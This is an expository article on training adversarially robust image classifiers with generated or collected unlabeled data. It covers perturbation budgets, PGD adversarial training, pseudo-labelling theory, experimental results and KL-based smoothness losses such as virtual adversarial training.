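# Training robust classifiers with generated unlabeled data

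## Background: attacks on classifiers, robust training and generated images

Training on generated unlabeled data is a way to make machine-learning classifiers, so far mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Robust training counters this by penalising the classifier when such an alteration changes its prediction. The penalty can compare the predictions for the original and altered images, so it doesn't need true labels. The images can therefore come from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data. Since 2021, researchers have trained robust classifiers on millions of generated images where the original dataset has only 50,000 real ones.

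### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes people could hardly see made a network misclassify images, and that the same changes could make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify them too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled an image. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more worrying case, in which a vision system reads an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

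Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·n. Each shift is tiny, but they all raise the total, and even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values.

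The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration allowed. Researchers measure it in two main ways:

- The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single value. The usual figure for small images is 8/255, so each of the 3,072 values may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
- The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually to 0.5 (or 128/255, which is nearly the same). An attacker can spend it evenly, at about 2.3 steps per value, or move one value by half its range and leave the rest alone.

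Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Most work in this area assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's weights and can compute with them. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a stronger attack may find alterations that the first one missed.

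### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

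Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation, S for the set of perturbations within the budget and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that gives the highest loss for given weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize this maximum loss. At each step, adversarial training attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images.

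Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^{(t)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where η is the step size and Π is a projection back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image (the weights stay fixed), which shows for every value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts: each value moves by η in the harmful direction.

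*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, which is a common setting. With this budget, the attack can change a colour value of 100, on the 0–255 scale, to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 107 and the gradient there is positive, the first step raises it to 109. This is outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108. Each step updates all 3,072 values at once, using a new gradient. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

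Mądry and colleagues studied empirically how close PGD comes to the true maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This proved somewhat too optimistic, as Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) found in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that an attack called MultiTargeted was significantly stronger than a computationally intensive version of PGD with random restarts.

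Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a wide network trained by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so a robust accuracy means little without the attack used to measure it. Adversarial training also takes far longer, since ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network to every weight update.

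Robustness on training images also fails to carry over to new images, a problem that extra data addresses. Uesato and colleagues point out that this kind of model resists attack on nearly 100% of its training images but on only 46% of test images, so 50,000 training images appear to be too few.

### Pseudo-labels

Semi-supervised learning uses data that is only partly labelled. One of its oldest forms is self-training. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes it in two steps: train a first classifier on the labelled data and use it to predict labels, called pseudo-labels, for the rest, then train a final classifier on all the data. A hard pseudo-label names one class, while a soft one spreads probability over several. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019)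 recommends soft labels, which preserve some uncertainty, as a guard against overfitting to the first classifier's guesses.

In their robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues changed one thing, using standard training for the first classifier, here called the labeller, and robust training only for the final one. The labeller has to classify unaltered images correctly and nobody will attack it, so standard training suits it better because it gives higher clean accuracy.

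### Generators

Three families of generative model appear in this work.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator that scores how likely an image is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real and generated images correctly, and the generator to produce images that score higher. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are GANs.

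A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each training image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution produces a new image.

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, it learns to remove varying amounts of random noise added to real images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) is an early example, and EDM is a later one.

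Some generators are class-conditional and let the user choose the class of the image, such as a ship. An unconditional generator does not offer this choice, so a person or a model has to label each image afterwards.

### Datasets and network names

Most experiments use a few public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Common ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs | 50,000 (5,000 per class) | 8/255 |
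| CIFAR-100 | Same format, 100 classes | 50,000 (500 per class) | 8/255 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs | About 73,000, plus 531,000 easier extra images | 4/255 or 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes in the usual version | About 1.3 million | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 dominates, partly because adversarial training on larger images costs so much more.

The classifiers are often WideResNets, networks of many layers with shortcut connections between them. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design. WRN-34-10 and WRN-70-16 are larger. Width matters more for robust classification than for ordinary classification. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though standard training could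 make them accurate.

### From collected to generated images

In 2019 four groups independently proposed using unlabeled images in robust training. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, and Najafi and colleagues removed labels from ordinary training sets and used those images as the unlabeled part. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues added new images from outside the training set for CIFAR-10, and both reported record robust accuracy on it. Later papers sometimes wrongly credit all four groups with adding outside data.

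Carmon and colleagues took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 colour pictures that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007), *Tiny images*, began gathering through internet search engines. The collection suited the purpose well because CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of its images fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for everything else. They kept the 50,000 best-scoring images per class, 500,000 in all, and left out any that closely resembled a test image.

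The collection's creators had taken their search terms automatically from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database that includes slurs. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited the collection in *Large image datasets* (2020). Their findings included nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur and pornographic pictures taken without consent, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The creators apologised and withdrew the dataset. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they said that the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee a clean version, and asked researchers to delete their copies.

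Generated images became the main source of extra training data from 2021. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained robust classifiers on samples from a DDPM, a VAE and BigGAN, each trained only on the original dataset. A month later, in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) reported gains in clean and robust accuracy on five datasets. The results surprised people because the generators had no access to outside images, and many researchers believed that generated samples were too uniform to improve classifiers.

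In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with generated images. The best earlier results were 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with collected images. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, report that the generated set had 100 million images, two hundred times as many as Carmon and colleagues had collected. Training with generated images still has a link to the withdrawn collection, because *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) traces both CIFAR datasets back to it.

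### The procedure in outline

Details differ from paper to paper, but the usual order of work is this:

1. **Train the labeller.** Give a classifier standard training on the real, labelled images.
2. **Train the generator.** Use the same images, or take a published generator that had no other training data.
3. **Draw samples.** Gowal and colleagues generate them in advance and store them, which is cheaper than making them during training. Huang and colleagues use sets of 1 million to 50 million for CIFAR-10.
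4. **Label the samples.** Run the labeller on each one and store its prediction as the pseudo-label.
5. **Select, if wanted.** Many researchers keep everything. Ghosh and colleagues favour samples near the boundary between classes, to get by with fewer.
6. **Train the robust classifier on the mixture.** Fill each batch with a fixed share of real images, the mixing ratio α, and make up the rest with generated ones. Attack all of them afresh at every step and update the weights with a robust loss.
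7. **Test on real images.** Measure clean accuracy on the unaltered test set and robust accuracy on the same set under attack, normally with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

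## Why inputs without labels can make a classifier more robust

A robust classifier must classify unaltered inputs correctly and keep the same predictions when an attacker alters those inputs. Only the first task requires labels, so extra unlabeled inputs can help a classifier whose main weakness is unstable predictions.

### Separating wrong answers from unstable ones

Uesato and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let the natural risk be the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier f gets wrong, and the adversarial risk the share it gets wrong under the worst perturbation δ in the budget S. Then

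$$R_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; R_{\text{nat}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}\Big]$$

If an attack succeeds on an input, either the prediction was already wrong or the attack changed it. The expectation on the right, which Uesato and colleagues call the smoothness loss, is the share of inputs on which an attacker can change the prediction. It does not depend on the true label y, so a training procedure can estimate and reduce it on unlabeled inputs. Labels are still necessary for the natural risk, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every input has a smoothness loss of zero.

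The inequality also gives a rough test of whether extra inputs are worth collecting. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the smoothness loss is at least 41.5 points, based on the gap between clean accuracy and robust accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. That is over three times the natural risk. Such networks are already stable on their training images, so more inputs should help. If robust accuracy is low even on the training images, the network is probably too small. Uesato and colleagues had this problem after adding a large unlabeled set, and moved to deeper networks.

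### A model in which robustness needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explained why stability takes more data than ordinary accuracy in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x consists of d numbers, equal to yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each number. The learner has to estimate the vector μ from examples.

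Carmon and colleagues scale the model so that ‖μ‖² = d and σ² = √(n₀d), where n₀ is roughly the number of labelled examples that ordinary classification needs. The attacker may shift every number in the input by up to ε, with ε below ½. If μ is a vector of ones, each number averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise much larger than 1 hides this average. An attack with ε = 0.4 lowers the average from 1 to 0.6, so a classifier that knew μ would still do very well.

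The learner uses a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of θᵀx, and sets θ to the average of yᵢxᵢ over the labelled examples. Its error rates have closed forms:

$$\text{standard error}=Q(a),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\!\left(a-\frac{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),\qquad a=\frac{\mu^{\top}\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and a measures how well θ lines up with μ. Estimation errors in the weights mostly cancel on an unaltered input, because the noise in that input is unrelated to them. Under attack, thousands of these small errors add up, because the attacker sees every weight and pushes each number in the input against the sign of its weight.

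With at least n₀ labelled examples, the expected standard error is at most one third. Carmon and colleagues prove that 4n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples suffice for a robust error of at most 0.1%. Schmidt and colleagues show that with no more than n₀·ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as guessing. As d grows, the gap widens between the number of examples needed for robustness and the number needed for ordinary accuracy.

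### Self-training closes the gap

Carmon and colleagues then show that the additional examples can all be unlabeled. The learner computes θ from n₀ labeled examples, uses it to pseudo-label ñ unlabeled inputs, and averages the pseudo-labeled inputs to get a final θ. If ñ is at least 288n₀·ε²√(d/n₀), the expected robust error is again at most 0.1%.

The proof depends on what a wrong pseudo-label does to the average. The final vector is

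$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\,\mu + \text{averaged noise},$$

where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong pseudo-labels make γ smaller, which shortens the vector but leaves it pointing along μ. A linear classifier uses only the sign of θᵀx, so the length makes no difference. Meanwhile the averaged noise shrinks as ñ grows, and the direction of the final vector approaches that of μ. One complication is that the pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the inputs. That dependence runs along a single direction, the labeller's own θ, and in the other d − 1 directions the noise averages out as usual.

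Take n₀ = 10, d = 100,000 and ε = 0.4. Then σ² = 1,000, √(d/n₀) = 100 and ε²√(d/n₀) = 16.

- **Ten labelled examples.** Here a is about 1, which gives a standard error of about 16%. The attack subtracts about 3.2 from a, and the robust error is about 98%.
- **640 labelled examples** (4 × 10 × 16). Now a is about 6.2. The attack can subtract at most 4, so the robust error is at most about 1.2%.
- **Ten labelled and about 46,000 unlabeled examples** (288 × 10 × 16). This is the number in the theorem for self-training.

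The figure of 46,000 is pessimistic because its constant allows for γ as low as 1/6, whereas a labeler with 16% error gives γ = 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Matching the 640 labeled examples then takes about 640/0.68², or 1,400 unlabeled ones. In this example, using pseudo-labels instead of true labels roughly doubles the number of inputs needed.

Both guarantees also require ε²√(d/n₀) to exceed a constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify, and a value of 16 is too small for the promised 0.1%. The main term of their bound is about 5% at 16 and falls to 0.1% only at about 56. The lower bound is also weak at this size, because it rules out learning from one labelled example but not from ten unless d is above about six million. The example shows how the formulas behave, but its numbers do not apply to images.

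Two of the other 2019 groups reached similar results with different methods. Uesato and colleagues assume less noise, at most d^¼/32 per number, so the labeler needs only one labeled example. The robust error then falls to 1% with about a constant times ε²√d unlabeled inputs. Zhai and colleagues replace pseudo-labels with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model, this is the direction of μ, and labels are needed only to determine which end belongs to which class. Najafi and colleagues start from distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst data distribution close to the observed one. They weight the possible labels of each unlabeled input according to the adversarial loss.

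### Label cost and generator cost

These theorems bound the error from above, and they don't explain why pseudo-labels do so much less for standard training. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, work out the error itself for linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks. They compare the robust risk of the trained model with that of the best robust model of the same kind. With many labelled examples, the difference is approximately

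$$\text{excess robust risk} \approx \text{label cost} + \text{generator cost} + \text{a cross term}$$

Training on generated inputs adds error from two sources. The labeller makes mistakes, and the inputs are limited in number and may follow a different distribution from the real one. Real unlabeled inputs can be treated as samples from an ideal generator, for which the error from the inputs goes to zero as their number grows. A poor generator adds a bias that more samples can't remove, though a few of its samples can still help.

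In standard training, a large pseudo-labelled set only reproduces the labeller. Xing and colleagues show that, as the number of such inputs grows, the error in the final weights becomes equal to the error in the labeller's weights, so nothing is gained. Robust training is different because the best robust model depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on how labels follow from them. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ, its weights are

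$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I+\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0,$$

where θ₀ holds the best weights for unaltered inputs and λ depends on the attack. Suppose λ = 1 and the input values are uncorrelated. A value with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The robust model relies on values that vary a lot, which a small perturbation disturbs relatively little. Unlabeled inputs reveal these variances. The same shrinking also reduces the labeller's mistakes, and it reduces them most for low-variance values, whose weights are the hardest to estimate. In simulations by Xing and colleagues, the label cost fell further below the error of adversarial training without extra inputs as the attack grew stronger.

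The result for standard training applies to pseudo-labels that a fixed labeller assigns once. Methods that update the pseudo-labels during training can still improve clean accuracy.

The benefit of unlabeled inputs depends on how many labels are already available. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) study minimax rates in *Unlabeled Data Help*. A minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error as data accumulates. They find that unlabeled inputs alone reduce the error by a constant factor but don't change the rate. The rate can improve when the unlabeled inputs come with extra attributes related to the label. In one simulation, adversarial training on 100 labelled examples with five input values each gave an excess risk of 0.0096. Adding 20,000 pseudo-labelled inputs reduced it only to 0.0091. Giving each input two extra attributes improved the labeller and reduced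 the excess risk to 0.0021. With true labels, it was 0.0005.

The minimax analysis is consistent with the Gaussian theorem of Carmon and colleagues because the two results cover opposite situations. The minimax analysis assumes many more examples than input values, while the Gaussian theorem assumes many more input values than labelled examples. In that second situation, the small errors in the weights give an attacker the most to exploit.

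### Experiments that removed labels

Researchers can test these ideas on real images by hiding some of the labels in a training set. The images without labels then come from the right distribution, and their true labels are available for comparison. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. They attacked the classifiers with a 20-step version of the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues kept all 73,000 labels of the main SVHN training set and hid those of the 531,000 extra images. They attacked with PGD, using 100 steps and ten restarts at ε = 4/255. The table gives robust accuracies.

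| Labelled images | Extra images | No extra images | Extra images without labels | Extra images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

Without labels, the extra images gave 94%, 91% and 96% of the improvement they gave with labels. Uesato and colleagues report their share as over 95%, slightly more than their accuracies support. In all of Carmon and colleagues' SVHN comparisons, including those of certified accuracy, true labels added at most one point. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues still reached 51.9% with only 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

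A standard classifier trained on the 73,000 labelled SVHN images had 96.6% clean accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 98.2% with true labels. As expected, pseudo-labels gave less than a third of the gain from true labels. In robust training on the same images, pseudo-labels gave nearly all of the gain from true labels.

Two further experiments by Uesato and colleagues suggest that unlabeled images help mainly by making predictions more stable. In the first, they trained only for stable predictions on the unlabeled images, without stored pseudo-labels. This variant was the weakest of the three they tried, yet it gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN over the best training without unlabeled images. In the second, they deliberately corrupted the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy stayed roughly flat until about 20% of the labels were wrong, and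 had dropped by less than ten points when half were wrong. Standard training was much more sensitive to errors from a real, weak labeller, with clean accuracy falling by about 0.78 points for each additional point of labelling error. Fixed pseudo-labels also help, since the variants that used them did better on CIFAR-10 when unlabeled images were plentiful.

### Adding collected images

Experiments that hide labels show how much unlabeled inputs help, but in practice the aim is to improve on a fully labelled dataset. Carmon and colleagues added their 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10. They compared the resulting model with one trained by TRADES on the labelled images alone. TRADES is a robust training method that adds a sensitivity penalty to the classification loss, and their own training used the same kind of loss. They tested robustness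 using a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts at ε = 8/255, tuned to reduce their own model's accuracy as much as possible.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 images added | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Standard self-training, 500,000 images added | 0% | 96.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by 7.1 points and clean accuracy by 4.8. The network was slightly smaller than the TRADES one, so size does not explain the gain. Both robust models scored about 65% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, but this attack was weaker against both, so the result is a less informative measure of their true robustness. Altered copies of the labelled images worked less well than new images. Cutout, which hides a random square of each image, reached 51.2%, and AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations, reached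 47.4%.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the attack. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 collected images and used a network as deep as the TRADES one. Their model beat TRADES by 5.07 points (62.18% to 57.11%) against the 20-step attack, but by only 0.77 points (53.35% to 52.58%) against their much stronger MultiTargeted attack. A far deeper network raised that second lead to 3.72 points, so part of that improvement comes from network size. The result of Carmon and colleagues has held up better. Xing and colleagues quote later figures of 59.53% with the collected images and 53.08% without. Both are lower than the earlier figures, but the gain is still more than six points.

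### Inputs that do not fit the task

Collected images never match the labelled ones perfectly, and generated images may not either. Carmon and colleagues model the extreme case, in which some unlabeled inputs are pure noise, unrelated to either class. Let α be the share of unlabeled inputs that are relevant (here only; elsewhere α is the mixing ratio). The signal in the average is multiplied by α while the noise stays the same, so self-training needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs and 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half are relevant, the 46,000 inputs in the example become about 184,000, of which 92,000 are relevant. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, self-training needs at least 1/α² times as many inputs.

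Irrelevant images did less harm when they were real. Carmon and colleagues replaced varying shares of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection, few of which showed any CIFAR-10 class. Adversarial training gained nearly as much with 80% relevant images as with the full selection, and still gained noticeably with 50%. With only random images, the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy was no lower than without extra images. When they trained with random noise added to the images instead of attacks, as they did for certified defences, sets with 20% relevant images or fewer did harm.

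Uesato and colleagues also saw harm under adversarial training. When they increased the number of collected images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.35% to 48.99% and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. They attribute this to the larger share of images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had successfully used 500,000 images from the same collection after training a separate classifier to select relevant ones, so the choice of images seems to matter more than the number.

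A mismatch can also be systematic, as when unlabeled photographs show the right objects in a different style. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, measure this mismatch as the distance each class average has moved, divided by the distance between the two class averages in the unlabeled data. They prove that if this ratio stays below a constant of at most ¼, the unlabeled data can still close the gap between standard and robust learning. If the ratio reaches ½, robust error is at least 49% in the worst case.

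The effect of a shift depends on its direction as well as the ratio. Deng and colleagues also describe a domain in which both class averages lie half as far from the origin, in unchanged directions. Its ratio is exactly ½, yet the robust error is no higher than with unlabeled data from the original domain. A shift is ruinous when the differences between the new classes have little to do with the differences between the old ones.

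For a practical test, Deng and colleagues built Cheap-10, a set of about 500,000 images gathered within hours through keyword searches on Bing. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the keyword labels on only 68% of the images. Robust self-training with these images reached 58.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES and 62.5% for Carmon and colleagues, who used more carefully chosen images.

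### From linear models to deep networks

The theory covers classifiers that are linear, or linear in features fixed before training. Deng and colleagues extend the Gaussian model by passing its inputs through a nonlinear function, and the gap between standard and robust learning remains. But a deep network learns its features during training, and none of these results describes how adversarial training changes those features.

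The Gaussian theorem also assumes that the unlabeled inputs are fresh draws from the true distribution, which samples from a generator trained on the labelled examples are not. In the Gaussian model, suppose a generator estimates μ from ten labelled examples and then produces millions of inputs around that estimate. Averaging them gives back the same estimate, with the same robust error of about 98%. Generated data can help only if the generator captures something about the inputs that robust training on the same examples would miss. Xing and colleagues give an example in which the generator uses the fact that most input values are nearly uncorrelated. Whether image generators provide a comparable advantage has to be tested experimentally.

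The models differ from networks most clearly in how accuracy relates to robustness. Carmon and colleagues note that in the Gaussian model, a sufficiently accurate standard classifier is automatically robust. Self-training in that model is plain averaging and involves no attacks, so the unlabeled inputs alone produce the robustness. A deep network trained with standard self-training reaches 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. It needs both the extra inputs and a loss that penalises changes in its predictions under attack.

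## Choosing the loss for inputs without labels

A generated input has no true label, so a robust loss can instead use the classifier's own prediction for the unaltered input or a pseudo-label from the labeller. Losses differ mainly in which of these they use and in how they find the altered input.

They all fit one general objective:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{sup}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\theta,\tilde{x}_j)$$

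The first term averages a supervised loss over the n real inputs and their labels. The second averages a penalty P over the m generated inputs, and λ sets its weight. Most versions of P use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of class probabilities, q, lies from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two lists are equal and positive otherwise.

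### A worked example

Suppose a logistic classifier takes two input values and has the weights 2 and −1. Its logit z is the weighted sum of these values plus a constant, and it gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an input with z = 1, this probability is 0.731.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The logit falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the probability drops to 0.668. The divergence is

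$$0.731\,\log\frac{0.731}{0.668}+0.269\,\log\frac{0.269}{0.332}\approx 0.0092.$$

The classifier still predicts class 1, so this attack has failed, and the smoothness loss of Uesato and colleagues is zero here because it counts only changed predictions. Gradient descent can't minimize such a count directly, because small changes to the classifier's weights usually leave it the same. The KL divergence also increases when the classifier becomes less confident, so training can reduce it gradually.

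### What the penalty measures for small changes

For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence has a simple approximation. Write p(x) for the predicted probabilities at x and expand KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) in powers of δ. The first-order term is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The second-order term remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log p_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log p_k(x)^{\top}$$

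F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, although it is more usually taken with respect to the weights. For a logistic classifier with weight vector w, it equals p(1−p)wwᵀ. In the example, the approximation gives ½ × 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0088, close to the exact 0.0092.

The formula connects these losses to older methods that penalise gradients directly. The quantity δᵀFδ is the average squared slope of the log-probabilities in the direction δ, so a lower KL penalty means flatter predictions around the input. F also equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, so a KL penalty is a weighted Jacobian penalty. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes two forerunners. Bishop showed that adding Gaussian noise to training inputs is equivalent to adding a smoothness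 penalty to the loss. Gu and Rigazio penalised the Jacobian one layer at a time to save computation, but this did little to reduce test error.

The weighting makes the penalty largest when the classifier's predicted probability is near 0.5. A fall of 0.3 in the logit gives a penalty of about 0.011 when the probability is 0.5, but only about 0.0004 when it is 0.99.

### Losses based on the classifier's own prediction

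**Virtual adversarial training (VAT).** Miyato and colleagues designed VAT to improve ordinary accuracy when labels are scarce. Their penalty is

$$P_{\text{VAT}}=\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+r)\big)$$

Here θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant. The prediction made with θ̂ acts as a "virtual" label, which gives the method its name.

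Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start at x, because the gradient of the divergence is zero there. VAT uses the Fisher approximation instead. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst small perturbation points along the direction in which F is largest, and a method called power iteration finds that direction:

1. Compute the prediction at x and store it as the target.
2. Move x a tiny distance in a random direction d.
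3. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the input at this point. It is approximately proportional to Fd.
4. Rescale the gradient to length ε to get the perturbation r.
5. Compute the KL divergence at x + r and update the weights to reduce it.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the new direction would improve the estimate, but one round was enough for ordinary accuracy. According to Miyato and colleagues, VAT takes at most three times as much computation as standard training. In the logistic example, F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so one round finds the exact direction. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.005.

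**Online targets.** Uesato and colleagues keep this penalty but replace the one-round search with ten steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget:

$$P_{\text{OT}}=\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

UAT-OT stands for unsupervised adversarial training with online targets, meaning targets that change as the classifier learns. Its supervised term is also adversarial, whereas VAT uses ordinary cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct class) on the labelled inputs.

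Uesato and colleagues run PGD against the class that the classifier currently predicts for x, instead of searching directly for the largest KL divergence. If the random starting point makes the predicted class more likely, a direct search can make it more likely still. In the logistic example, such a search would raise the logit to 1.3, where the divergence is 0.0084. This is almost as large as at the true worst point, but the classifier has become more confident in its prediction. Uesato and colleagues found that attacking the predicted class worked better, though they still minimise the KL divergence when updating the weights.

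**Stability training.** The third penalty replaces the search with random noise:

$$P_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

Each step of stability training needs only a noisy copy of the input and two predictions. In the experiments of Carmon and colleagues, it took less than a fifth of the GPU time of an adversarial training step.

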